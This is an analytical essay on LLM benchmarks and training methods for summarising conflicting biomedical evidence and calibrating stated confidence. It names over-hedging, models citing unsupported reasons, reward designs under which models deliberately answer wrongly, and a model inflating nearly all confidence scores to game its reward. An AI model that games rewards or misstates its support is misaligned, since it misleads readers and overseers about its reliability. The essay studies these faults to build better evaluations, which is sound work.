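The models first had to name the state of the evidence. In a separate request, they wrote an answer with a main conclusion of up to 60 words, its sources, a justification and limitations. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, then marked each answer for behaviour and agreement. For behaviour, the judge did not see the reference answer. It checked whether the answer did what the state of the evidence required, committed to a position where necessary, stuck to the abstracts, covered the important evidence and was consistent. For agreement, it compared the main conclusion with the reference answer.

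On average, the models correctly classified 80.5% of compatible sets of abstracts but only 50.6% of substantive conflicts. They misclassified 34.9% of substantive conflicts as apparent ones, which are disagreements explained by the study conditions. They also misclassified 29.7% of apparent conflicts as compatible evidence.

The models mostly hedged on substantive conflicts, although one might expect models that underestimate conflict to answer too firmly. The table shows how often five of the models agreed with the reference after being told the state of the evidence and how to handle it.

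| Model | Compatible | Apparent conflict | Substantive conflict | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 89.31% | 77.25% | 4.10% | 98.96% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.68% | 72.48% | 7.44% | 57.59% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 91.88% | 91.56% | 9.62% | 99.79% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 96.39% | 92.56% | 19.10% | 99.79% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92.29% | 93.01% | 33.85% | 99.79% |

Across all eight models, agreement on substantive conflicts ranged from 4.10% to 33.85%. Part of the contrast with apparent conflicts comes from the design. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the apparent-conflict questions to name the relevant condition, such as the cell type, so the models didn't have to work out which condition mattered. Four of the eight models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, also ran with step-by-step reasoning off or set to a minimum, which may have hurt them most on questions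 that require weighing evidence.

A second judge, Gemini 3.6 Flash, marked a sample of 400 answers. It was more lenient on substantive conflicts, finding agreement in 23.61% of cases compared with the first judge's 14.58%, but its marks also showed the large drop.

An automated procedure then assigned a main cause to each of the 5,376 answers on substantive conflicts that disagreed with the reference. It classed 69.16% as failing to prefer any conclusion and only 1.49% as misreading the evidence. The 69.16% figure pools all eight models and describes the weaker ones best. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best model, failed more often by choosing a different conclusion that at least one abstract supported (41.86% of its failures) than by refusing to choose one (31.59%).

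In MedEvidence, by contrast, models seldom chose "uncertain effect" from a fixed list of answers. How often models hedge may depend partly on whether they pick a label or write their own conclusion, although the two tests also used different models and questions.

### Why naming the conflict did not settle it

Each model answered every question twice, once with only the question and abstracts and once with the state of the evidence and the rules for handling it. The table shows the results for substantive conflicts, averaged over the eight models.

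| Measure | Question and abstracts only | State and rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Did what the state required (chose a side and justified it) | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| Main conclusion committed to one position | 10.0% | 20.4% |
| Claims and reasons supported by the abstracts | 75.2% | 71.4% |
| Covered the important evidence | 80.3% | 79.7% |
| Parts of the answer consistent | 67.2% | 61.2% |
| Passed all behaviour checks | 5.0% | 15.1% |
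| Agreed with the reference | 12.9% | 13.8% |

The added information established that the conflict was real and required the model to choose a side, but it did not indicate which side had the better evidence. The model needed a reason to prefer one side, and the rules did not allow it to rely on the number of studies, the order of the sources or quality rankings that it had not been given. The abstracts for a question averaged only 929 words in total, so they often had little room for the methodological details that would justify a preference. Some models complied by giving reasons that the abstracts did not support, or by choosing a side and then withdrawing the choice under "limitations".

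With the added information, 942 answers passed every behaviour check, and 425 of those (45%) agreed with the reference. If most of these questions have two possible answers in opposite directions, a coin toss would agree about as often. Without the added information, only 315 answers passed, but 58% of those agreed. The instruction to choose therefore produced more well-formed answers, but readers would have had little reason to trust the choices.

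Zhang and colleagues tried two other prompts on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. One had the model extract each study's conditions and findings into a table before answering, which did not help. The other made it clearer that the model could compare study designs described in the abstracts. With that prompt, agreement rose from 6 to 9 of 100 substantive conflicts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

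Inconsistencies in the judge's verdicts also cast doubt on the figures for commitment. Without the added information, the judge marked 805 answers as agreeing with the reference, which required their conclusions to take a clear position. When it checked behaviour, it marked only about 624 conclusions as committed to one, so at least 175 answers must have received contradictory verdicts.

### Whether refusing to choose is a fault

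Under the benchmark's rules, an answer to a substantive conflict fails if it takes no side, "even if scientifically defensible". Zhang and colleagues write that reviewers kept substantive conflicts only where one conclusion was clearly better supported. They argue that biomedical papers, unlike web pages, differ in ways that make some evidence clearly stronger, as when a randomised trial contradicts preliminary findings. A model that lists both findings without weighing them leaves the hardest part of the work to the reader. An answer may still state its conclusion cautiously, and it must report important opposing evidence.

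The argument is convincing when the abstracts contain a good reason to prefer one side. A doctor would rightly be annoyed by a summary that gave a randomised trial and a preliminary finding equal weight. But the argument also depends on the reviewers correctly identifying the stronger side from abstracts alone, and the ANP and renin example shows how hard that can be.

The wider literature supports the reference answer that ANP inhibits renin. *Specialty grand challenge*, a recent review of hormones and the kidney, describes ANP as reducing renin secretion. An older review, *Effects of atrial natriuretic factor on blood pressure and the renin-angiotensin-aldosterone system* (1986), also reports marked inhibition in intact animals, but adds that ANP may slightly stimulate renin when blood flow to the kidney is impaired. With that information, at least part of the conflict would disappear,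 and the best answer would give both the usual effect and the exception.

The models had only four abstracts, though, and were told not to use outside knowledge. Zhang and colleagues classified the disagreement as one that the abstracts did not explain. The paper reports that the reviewers chose inhibition but not why. If an abstract contained a good reason for that choice, such as a more direct measurement, the models over-hedged by not choosing. Otherwise, "these studies disagree, and the abstracts do not show why" was a fair answer, even though a physiologist could have said more.

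Other details suggest that the references are not always the better-supported side. To propose a reference, an LLM agent marked which abstracts supported or opposed each candidate answer, and a formula ranked the candidates. Each candidate starts at 0.5 and moves up or down according to z, the total strength of the supporting abstracts minus that of the opposing ones:

score = 0.5 ± 0.5 × z² / (1 + z²)

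The sign is the same as z's. Original studies have a strength of 0.65 and reviews 0.62, plus up to 0.02 for the journal's ranking. In the five-trial example, three trials support "the drug works" and two oppose it. Without the journal adjustment and any links between the trials, z is 0.65, and the claim scores 0.65 against 0.35 for "the drug does not work". The formula thus behaves like vote counting and does not account for trial size. It also uses the number of studies and the ranking of journals, which the models were not allowed to use.

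The reviewers then had to confirm that the state was correct, that the answer addressed the question and that the abstracts fully supported it. None of these checks directly tested whether the evidence for the answer was stronger than the evidence against it. Of the 1,500 proposed substantive conflicts, 780 (52%) passed the reviewers and a final LLM filter, compared with 96% of the compatible items. The filtering probably removed many doubtful cases, but the 52% pass rate also shows that the proposed labels or answers for conflicting evidence were often open to dispute.

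At least one questionable reference answer remained. It links having two copies of a common variant of MTHFR, a gene involved in processing folate, to a higher risk of colorectal cancer. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered that the risk was lower, citing a meta-analysis and a review among the supplied abstracts, and was marked wrong. But *Meta Analysis of Methylenetetrahydrofolate Reductase (MTHFR) C677T polymorphism* also found that the variant may be associated with lower risk, and it cites three earlier meta-analyses with odds ratios between 0.83 and 0.93. *Unveiling the link* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a lower risk in Asian and mixed-race populations but a higher one in Indian populations. Gemini's answer was at least as defensible as the reference answer, so some of the disagreements counted as failures are probably not errors.

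### The risk of forcing an answer

Models that must take a side may do so for poor reasons, such as the order in which the evidence appears. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) had six small open models answer 920 health questions with only yes or no. Each question came with one web page supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it. Average accuracy was 82.5% when the correct page came first and 71.4% when it came second. Reversing the pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. With no pages at all, the models averaged 82.4%, so the conflicting pages made almost no difference to average accuracy when the correct one came first and lowered it when the correct one came second.

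Han and colleagues also tested letting the models abstain. Their method combines a model's confidence with a separate program's estimate of the chance that the answer is confidently wrong. When the incorrect page came first and the models aimed to answer only half the questions, their answers were 10.4 points more accurate than when they chose questions by confidence alone. But the researchers trained a separate version of the program for each arrangement of the evidence, and a version trained on other arrangements was less accurate. In practice, nobody would know which version to use, because they wouldn't know beforehand which page was wrong.

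### A different response for each kind of conflict

Cattan and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of what a model should do when research findings conflict. Their benchmark, introduced earlier, sets a proper response for each of five situations:

| Situation | Questions | Proper response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly, without adding doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the partial answers without presenting them as a debate |
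| Conflicting opinions or research findings | 115 | Describe the disagreement and summarise each side neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Prefer the latest information |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignore the inaccurate source |

A balanced account of the debate is therefore correct in only one of the five situations. A model that always gave one would do well on about a quarter of the benchmark and badly on most of the rest.

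Cattan and colleagues read 40 unsuitable responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash in "thinking" mode and found both faults. The model gave only one view or strongly favoured one when opinions or findings conflicted, but it often hedged needlessly when the sources agreed or some were merely out of date. A general instruction to be more cautious would help with the first fault but worsen the second.

Telling this model the correct type of conflict raised its share of suitable responses to conflicting opinions and findings from 36.2% to 87.9%. In Zhang and colleagues' test, similar help raised agreement on substantive conflicts by less than one percentage point. Much of the difference comes from the tasks, because a model told to summarise both sides neutrally needs little more information, while a model told to pick the better-supported side still has to work out which side that is. Correct labels also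 helped when the sources agreed, raising the share of suitable responses from 78.4% to 90.1%. But the models could not reliably identify the type of conflict on their own, and the best was right 65.3% of the time.

The weakness of Cattan and colleagues' scheme is that it treats "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" and "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?" alike. A neutral summary suits the first question, but it would over-hedge on the second if the evidence favoured one answer. Zhang and colleagues' rule has the opposite weakness, because it requires a choice even when the evidence is nearly balanced.

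### How added caution changes the scores

How a cautious remedy affects a model's scores depends on which rule the tester applies. The table shows the likely results for three summaries of the five trials, assuming the reference for Zhang and colleagues' test is "the drug reduces admissions".

| Summary | SmoothScore grade | Cattan and colleagues, conflicting findings | Zhang and colleagues, agreement |
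|---|---|---|---|
| "The drug cuts admissions by about 30%." | 4 | Fail | Pass |
| "Three trials found fewer admissions and two did not, so the effect is unclear." | 1 | Pass | Fail |
| "The drug may slightly reduce admissions, but the two largest trials found no benefit." | 1 | Pass | Pass |

A remedy that turned the overstated summary into the over-hedged one would count as a success on SmoothScore and on Cattan and colleagues' measure, but as a failure on Zhang and colleagues' measure. The overstated summary passes Zhang and colleagues' agreement check because the judge must ignore exact numbers, doses and populations, but it would probably fail their behaviour checks because it leaves out the two large trials. If the reviewers had instead chosen "the drug does not reduce admissions", even the faithful summary would fail the agreement check.

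Several prompts meant to make reports more balanced push models to hedge too much. The strictest prompt in *ConflictScore* allows definite claims only when several documents consistently support them, which rarely happens when sources substantively conflict. Yang and colleagues tell the model to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally. That is sensible when a poor search has returned one-sided sources, but it could stop a model from preferring a large trial to a small one.

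A cautious model can score very differently on different parts of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B agreed with the reference on 98.96% of the questions with insufficient evidence, where it was right to decline, but on only 4.10% of the substantive conflicts, where it had to choose. A tester who used only one of these groups would judge the model either well calibrated or useless, depending on the group. An average over both groups would hide the problem, because making the model more cautious could raise one score while lowering the other.

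## Training a model on the forecasts its readers make

The remedies so far either push a model towards caution, which can make it hedge too much, or make it choose a side, which can make it overstate the evidence. A good training target would penalise both faults. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed one that scores the reader's forecasts instead of the text. The model writes a paragraph, a reader uses it to answer a related question, and the model gets a higher reward when the reader assigns a higher probability to the correct answer.

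### Calibration measured in the reader

Calibration is easy to define for a single claim with a percentage attached. A paragraph makes many claims, hedges some of them in words, and has no overall probability of being right. Band and colleagues get round this by asking what the paragraph leads a reader to expect. Suppose a doctor reads a model's clinical note, z, and later faces a question, x, such as "What is the diagnosis?" The doctor gives each possible answer y a probability, f(x,z)_y. The model is calibrated for this reader if the probabilities match how often the answers are right:

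Pr(the top answer is right, given that the reader assigns it probability β) = β, for every β

A stricter version applies the same test to every answer the reader considers, not just the top one. Under either version, whether a text is calibrated depends on who reads it. A paragraph that calls a diagnosis "likely" might be calibrated for a doctor who reads the word as 75% but not for one who reads it as 60%.

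The definition comes from decision theory. Suppose a doctor loses 1 point for a wrong diagnosis and 0.3 points for saying "I don't know". The doctor should then name a diagnosis only when at least 70% sure. If the text is calibrated, diagnoses named at 80% confidence are wrong 20% of the time, so the doctor can calculate the expected loss before learning the answers.

### Why honest probabilities earn the most

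The reward is log f(x,z)_y, where y is now the correct answer. It is zero if the reader gave that answer a probability of 1, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero.

One of Band and colleagues' test questions asks which gene is most commonly mutated in Tay-Sachs disease. Their trained model gave a 70% chance to HEXA, the correct answer, and 30% to another gene, GAA. Suppose that these figures match how often the model is right when it has this much information, and that readers adopt whatever probability it states. The table compares the average log reward with a simpler reward equal to the probability assigned to the correct answer.

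| Stated chance of HEXA | Average log reward | Average simple reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 90% | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| 99% | −1.39 | 0.70 |

The simple reward keeps rising as the model exaggerates, but the average log reward peaks when the stated chance equals the true chance. If the true chance is p and the stated chance is q, the average log reward is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its slope, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only when q = p. Scoring rules whose average is best only at the true chance are called strictly proper, and the Brier score is another example.

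A model can still lose reward because it lacks information. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents, separates this information gap from a reporting gap, in which the forecast departs from what the available information supports. An agent has an information gap if it never finds trials D and E, and a reporting gap if it reads all five trials and still writes that the drug cuts admissions by 30%. The log reward penalises both gaps, but a low score does not show which one caused it.

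### Two stages of training

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. The first stage, summary distillation, taught it to express confidence. They turned 10,000 trivia questions into requests for a paragraph and sampled eight paragraphs for each. Claude 2 then merged the eight into one, expressing confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared. If six of the eight named *Treasure Island* as the book, the merged paragraph might say there was a 75% chance that this was correct. Fine-tuning on the merged paragraphs taught the model to write this way in a single attempt.

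This stage assumes that the answers a model repeats across samples are more likely to be right. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) supports this for questions with one right answer. On school maths problems, confidence based on agreement among samples had an expected calibration error of 0.054, compared with 0.146 for the confidence the model stated when asked.

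The second stage, decision-based reinforcement learning, applied the log reward on another 40,000 trivia questions. Human readers would have been too slow and expensive, so Band and colleagues trained two small models to imitate Claude's forecasts. One listed every answer that a paragraph offered, and the other gave each answer a probability. Because the second model judged each answer separately, its probabilities could add up to more than 100%, and a paragraph might have earned a high reward by making several rival answers seem certain. A penalty on totals other than 100% removed this incentive. Another penalty kept the model close to its first-stage writing, which made it harder for the model to exploit the simulated reader's mistakes.

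### Results on trivia, science and biographies

For comparison, Band and colleagues trained the same base model to be factual by rewarding paragraphs that contained the correct answer. Each cell below gives accuracy, then ECE, which here compares the reader's confidence with how often the reader's top answer was right. For the biographies, an LLM checked each claim instead.

| Test | Factuality training | Summary distillation only | Both stages |
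|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3%, 0.367 | 61.0%, 0.166 | 64.7%, 0.108 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6%, 0.404 | 57.4%, 0.163 | 60.1%, 0.116 |
| Jeopardy | 64.1%, 0.359 | 62.5%, 0.162 | 65.7%, 0.088 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 56.1%, 0.439 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 56.9%, 0.213 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 38.0%, 0.620 | 38.5%, 0.389 | 38.9%, 0.342 |
| Biographies | 39.9%, 0.601 | 44.5%, 0.301 | 46.8%, 0.266 |

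The model with both stages had the lowest ECE on every test without losing accuracy, although it had trained only on TriviaQA questions. Its confidence varied widely, so it did not get a low ECE by giving every answer the same probability.

The gap between the first and last columns overstates what the reward achieved. Factuality-trained paragraphs contain no statements of confidence, so Band and colleagues counted every answer as 100% confident, which makes the ECE equal to the error rate. The fairer comparison is between the last two columns, where the second stage cut ECE by about a third on TriviaQA but only from 0.389 to 0.342 on BioASQ.

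The trained model was still badly calibrated on BioASQ, the test closest to medical evidence. If it was overconfident at every level, readers were about 73% confident on average in answers that were right 39% of the time. In one example, when asked which proteins an amino-acid signal requires, the model gave 70% to a wrong answer and 10% to the correct one.

The biographies became more accurate as well as better calibrated, but Band and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy partly to less precise claims, which are more likely to be true. A developer would need to check separately that the text had not become too vague to be useful.

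The human results are also weaker evidence than they seem. The crowdworkers saw the correct answer beside each paragraph and reported the highest probability the paragraph supported and whether its top answer was correct. They were reporting the model's forecast more than making their own, and most of the confidence statements were plain percentages, which left little to interpret. Band and colleagues also dropped five of their 15 crowdworkers, whose agreement with Claude had fallen sharply, so selection partly explains the remaining agreement between people and Claude.

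GPT-4 did nearly as well without any training. Asking it to state probabilities hardly helped on TriviaQA (ECE of 0.212, against 0.220 without the request). Showing it eight merged paragraphs as examples lowered its ECE to 0.119, with 80% accuracy. For a stronger model, good examples may provide much of the benefit of the first stage.

### What later work kept and changed

Later experiments confirm that training on a proper scoring rule improves calibration, though many of them leave out the reader and the paragraph. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-7B give a short answer and a confidence. The model earned a point for being right, minus the squared gap between its confidence and the outcome. On questions that require combining several passages, some of which the researchers had removed, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03 with this reward and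 0.37 after ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers. Accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%, respectively). On six other sets of questions, ordinary training raised the base model's ECE from 0.40 to 0.46, while the new reward lowered it to 0.21.

When a model chooses which answer to be scored on, the log reward can favor wrong answers. If the model has a 50% chance of being right and says so, it receives an average of 0.25 under Damani and colleagues' reward, but −0.19 if a log score replaces the squared gap. It would receive more, about zero, by giving an absurd answer with almost no confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that models do learn to answer some questions wrongly on purpose under badly designed rewards, and worked out which rewards prevent it. Band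 and colleagues' version avoids this problem because it always scores the probability that the reader gives to the true answer. An absurd paragraph would leave that probability near zero and receive a heavy penalty.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. They trained it on 7,076 questions about news events, such as whether a government would suspend a tariff by a given date. They gave the model only articles published before a cutoff and took the answers from later articles. On 965 new questions, training with the log reward cut ECE from 0.110 to 0.043, and the Brier reward cut it to 0.057. The Brier-trained model had a marginally better Brier score. The main comparison used only one training run for each reward, so the evidence that training helps is stronger than the evidence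 about which reward is better.

Band and colleagues did not give their model documents, which summaries of research depend on. Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that giving a model a retrieved document raised its accuracy but also its overconfidence. Their system, CalibRAG, takes 20 documents, predicts how likely a simulated user is to decide correctly after reading guidance based on each one, and uses only the best. On one set of questions, CalibRAG had an ECE of 0.106 and an accuracy of 42.4%, compared with 0.248 and 38.5% when an LLM ranked the documents by relevance.

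CalibRAG also did better than other calibration methods on medical questions. But choosing a single document defeats the purpose of a synthesis. If the system picked trial A, the user would not learn about trial D from the summary, however good the confidence estimate was.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead adjusts a model's estimated confidence, looks up hedging phrases that fit the adjusted estimate, and rewrites the finished answer with them. This could make wording more consistent, but the result depends on whether the estimate measures the right kind of uncertainty.

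### Agreement among samples and agreement among studies

Summary distillation measures how consistently a model gives an answer, which may have little to do with how consistently the studies support that answer. Suppose all eight paragraphs about the five-trial example say that the drug cuts admissions by 30%, because the model counts trials the same way every time. The merged paragraph would state the claim with near certainty, and fine-tuning would train the model to repeat the overstatement.

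Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, found that when a model repeated the same wrong answer, comparing its answers with those of other models helped to reveal the error. The comparison would help if only one model counted votes, but not if they all did. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that methods for estimating a model's uncertainty worked best when gaps in its knowledge were the only source of doubt, and did worse when the question was ambiguous or had several good answers. Questions about mixed evidence are often of this second kind.

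Asking a model directly how strong the evidence is may not work either. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) reports that 22 open models did no better than chance when grading the evidence behind short clinical claims without seeing the studies. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations did better, but largely by relying on the wording of the claims, and it did not carry over to other grading systems. About 96% of the graded claims came from single trials that software had ranked for quality, so the test shows little about how well models grade a whole body of evidence.

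The second stage of Band and colleagues' training transfers better, because the reward depends on an answer from outside the model. But this stage needs thousands of questions with known answers, and "Does the drug work?" has no known answer while researchers still disagree.

The simulated readers also differ from real ones because Band and colleagues told them to ignore what they already knew, which isolates the effect of the paragraph. A cardiologist who reads a summary of heart trials will combine it with years of other evidence, and may discount a claim that a patient would accept. A developer could train with several kinds of simulated reader. *KnowledgeGain* (2026), which scores science news by how much people learn from it, uses five kinds and fits them to human readers' responses. They differ in prior knowledge and willingness to answer "I don't know".

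### A proposal: use held-out results as the answers

Meta-analyses could supply the missing answers. The following is a proposal. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a summariser this way.

In the simplest version, the model would summarise the trials in a Cochrane review without seeing the pooled result, and the reader would answer questions about that result. Polzak and colleagues reproduce a suitable example, in which two trials of a cholera vaccine gave risk ratios of 0.24 and 0.55, and the pooled ratio was 0.36 (interval 0.16 to 0.81). A question might be whether the pooled estimate shows that the vaccine at least halves the risk.

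The answer is yes, since 0.36 is below 0.5, and anyone with the two trials can calculate it. The reward would therefore favour text that made readers certain of that answer. But the interval extends to 0.81, so the evidence does not establish that the vaccine halves the risk. This version would usefully teach a model to pool results correctly, but not to convey the doubt that remains after pooling.

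A better version would use questions about results that appeared later, as Turtel and colleagues did with news. The model would summarise the trials published before a cutoff, and the reader would estimate the chance that the next large trial favours the treatment. For the five-trial example, the random-effects analysis implies a chance of about 75% that a new trial as precise as trial D would find fewer admissions with the drug. The table shows the average log reward for the three summaries from the first section, calculated from invented but plausible reader forecasts.

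| Summary | Reader's forecast of fewer admissions | Average log reward |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated: the drug cuts admissions by about 30% | 95% | −0.79 |
| Over-hedged: no conclusion is possible | 50% | −0.69 |
| Faithful: a slight reduction is possible, but the largest trials found none | 75% | −0.56 |

The reward is highest for the faithful summary and penalises both faults. A second question could test whether the summary conveys the size of the effect. The new trial has about a 38% chance of finding a reduction of at least 20%, but a reader of the overstated summary would probably put the chance much higher.

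The forecasting questions would need careful design. Even when excellent evidence shows a very small benefit, the next trial might point the other way almost half the time by chance. A reader asked only about that trial's direction would give a probability near 50%, as they might if the evidence were poor. Asking whether the estimate in an updated meta-analysis will stay within a certain range would come closer to what GRADE means by certainty.

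Later results can also share the faults of earlier ones. If publication bias makes the earlier trials look too favourable, it will do the same to the held-out trials, and the model will learn to predict the published literature instead of the drug's effect. Using only large, preregistered trials as answers would reduce this problem but leave fewer questions for training.

Suitable questions are already scarce. Band and colleagues used 40,000 questions for reinforcement learning alone, whereas MedEvidence has 284. Ha and colleagues' set is smaller still, at 81 meta-analyses, and they prompted for "central, affirmative findings", so a developer would need to substitute a neutral prompt. Hiding one trial at a time from each review and asking the reader to predict its result would produce many more questions. A review of five trials would yield five heavily overlapping questions. New trials are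 another source of questions. *CT Open* (2026) describes a public platform on which models assign probabilities to the outcomes of clinical trials. The platform tests direct forecasts, so a developer would have to add the earlier studies and a written summary.

The hidden results must not already be in the model's training data, and a cutoff date may not guarantee this. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) examines LLM forecasts of whether cancer trials will be completed, and warns that an outcome may be public before the results are posted. For example, a company might announce a trial's success months before it files the data. A model trained on the announcement could write a confident summary and receive a high reward for recalling the outcome.

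As with MedEvidence, a developer could check for this by also testing the model without the studies. Readers could similarly forecast the result before and after reading the summary, and the change in their score would show how much the summary helped.

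## Confidence scores for the claims in a long report

Band and colleagues judged a whole paragraph by the forecasts its readers made. But a research agent's report contains dozens of claims, some much more likely to be true than others. Several newer systems therefore attach a confidence score to each sentence or claim to show readers which ones to check. The score is usually an estimate of the chance that the statement is true, not of the strength of the evidence.

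Early confidence scores came from repeated sampling. A program asked the model the same question again, about ten times, and scored each sentence in the original answer by how well the new answers agreed with it. LUQ (2024) adapted this to long answers and was the leading method when *LOVEC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a replacement. Sampling is slow and misses any mistake that the model makes every time.

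### Training a model to score its own sentences

Zhang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, to end every sentence with a confidence from 0 to 10. During training, a fact-checking model compares each sentence with reference pages and rates its accuracy on the same scale. With both numbers divided by 10, a sentence with confidence c and accuracy f earns, apart from a scaling factor:

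reward = 1 + [f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c)] / R

R is a constant, and the reward for an answer is the average over its sentences. As with Band and colleagues' log reward, the model earns the most by reporting its confidence honestly. For a completely false sentence, the log term is −0.22 at 20% confidence and −2.30 at 90%, about ten times the penalty. The model therefore loses little by writing a false sentence if it labels the sentence as doubtful. This is deliberate, because the method is meant to flag errors more than to prevent them.

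The researchers tried two kinds of training. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question and learns to favour those with above-average rewards. In DPO, it learns to favour an answer with the fact-checker's scores over one with the same sentences but random wrong scores. The training questions came from WildHallu, a set of 7,919 topics that people had raised with chatbots.

The table shows how well Llama 3 8B scored the sentences of fixed texts. Each cell gives the expected calibration error (ECE), adapted to allow for partly correct sentences, followed by the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy.

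| Method | WildHallu | Biographies | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.060, 0.091 | 0.241, 0.012 | 0.237, 0.049 |
| LUQ (sampling) | 0.215, 0.568 | 0.295, 0.638 | 0.232, 0.625 |
| Imitating the fact-checker's scores | 0.152, 0.511 | 0.258, 0.560 | 0.259, 0.527 |
| GRPO | 0.025, 0.570 | 0.042, 0.647 | 0.062, 0.628 |
| DPO | 0.050, 0.604 | 0.073, 0.656 | 0.017, 0.631 |

Both kinds of training cut ECE sharply, including on the biographies and PopQA, which the models had not trained on. But GRPO ranked sentences hardly any better than LUQ, with correlations less than 0.01 higher. Most of GRPO's advantage comes from putting the scores on the right scale, and a simple adjustment to LUQ's scores might have achieved some of that. The trained model is also about 20 times faster than LUQ. The untrained model's low ECE on WildHallu means little, because its scores barely distinguished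 accurate sentences from inaccurate ones.

GPT-4o supplied the accuracy ratings for the tests. On 312 sentences, its ratings correlated at 0.88 with the average of two human annotators' ratings, which correlated at 0.91 with each other. That is good agreement, but the questions were about people, places and products, where a reference page is usually enough to check a claim. A score of 5 is also ambiguous, because the reward trains the model to give a 5 both to a sentence that is certainly half right and to one that is equally likely to be entirely right or entirely wrong.

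A developer who can't retrain a model can calibrate its confidence scores afterwards. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that splits an answer into claims of at most 15 words, has a separate verifier score each one, and rescales the scores using examples with known answers. The user can then accept each claim, reject it, look for more evidence or ask a person. When evidence is mixed, the word limit could separate a finding from its exception. For example, "The drug may slightly reduce admissions in adults over a year, but the largest trials found no benefit" has 18 words, so the pipeline would have to shorten or split it.

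### Learning confidence before accuracy

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, use the scores to decide what goes into the answer. Their model first reasons about the question, then lists atomic claims with a confidence for each, and finally writes an answer using only claims with a confidence of at least 0.8. Training has three stages:

1. **Format.** The model learns from about 3,000 examples to write checkable claims with confidence scores. An LLM first corrects the scores in these examples to above 0.8 for claims that a search supports, about 0.5 where the evidence is inconclusive and near 0 for unsupported claims. Reinforcement learning then rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the model's reasoning.
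2. **Confidence.** The model writes four responses to each prompt. Another LLM takes the one with the worst Brier score and corrects its confidence scores without changing the claims. The model learns to prefer the corrected version.
3. **Accuracy.** Each true claim earns 0.4 points and each false one loses 0.6, so a claim is worth making only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. This stage adjusts only the wording of the claims, to protect the confidence scores learned in the second.

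The stages are separate because training for both goals at once failed. As the model's claims became more accurate, it could get a high reward by giving every claim a high confidence score, and about 95% of its scores rose above 0.9.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on biographies and on FactBench, a set of questions that tend to produce false answers. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. LitCab is an earlier method that adjusts a model's word probabilities.

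| Model | FactBench: ECE, AUROC | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.162, 0.541 | 45.7% | 0.124, 0.691 |
| LitCab | 0.212, 0.575 | 45.7% | 0.125, 0.693 |
| After stage 1 | 0.157, 0.605 | 49.2% | 0.438, 0.618 |
| After stage 2 | 0.159, 0.648 | 64.7% | 0.195, 0.688 |
| After stage 3 | 0.136, 0.667 | 65.9% | 0.189, 0.676 |

The gains in accuracy are large. A competing model trained only for factual quality reached 47.1% on the biographies. The gains in calibration are smaller and less consistent. On FactBench, the fully trained model ranks a true claim above a false one only two times in three. On biographies, it is worse calibrated than the untrained model. Liu and Wang attribute this to the untrained model being nearly always unsure and often wrong, which happens to produce a low ECE. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a model equally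 unsure of everything would have an AUROC near 0.5, and the untrained model's was 0.691.

GRPO also produced different results in the two papers. Zhang and colleagues' models learned to score sentences well with it, but when Liu and Wang used it to train confidence alone, AUROC stayed at about 0.60, and only DPO raised it. Liu and Wang suggest that the rewards for different answers varied mostly because the claims differed, which hid the effect of the confidence scores. The papers used different rewards and units of text, so it's unclear which difference explains the results.

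The 0.8 threshold can remove important claims when the evidence is mixed. In a worked example that teaches the format, the claim that police killed two demonstrators before Chicago's Haymarket riot of 1886 has a confidence of 0.4, while the claim that they killed "several" has 0.95, so only the vaguer claim would reach the reader. In the five-trial example, "the drug reduces admissions" would probably count as inconclusive, get about 0.5 and be removed. A well-trained model might instead write "three small trials found a benefit and two large ones did not", which is certain and would be kept. If it doesn't, the answer will contain nothing on whether the drug works, and the reader won't know that the model left anything out.

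### Confidence that changes during a search

These models answer from memory, but in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026) describe a research agent that updates its confidence as it gathers evidence. An open-ended report has no correct answer to calibrate confidence against, so they divide it into smaller questions that might have one. A planner turns the topic into sections, a researcher writes and answers search queries for each section, and a writer assembles the report.

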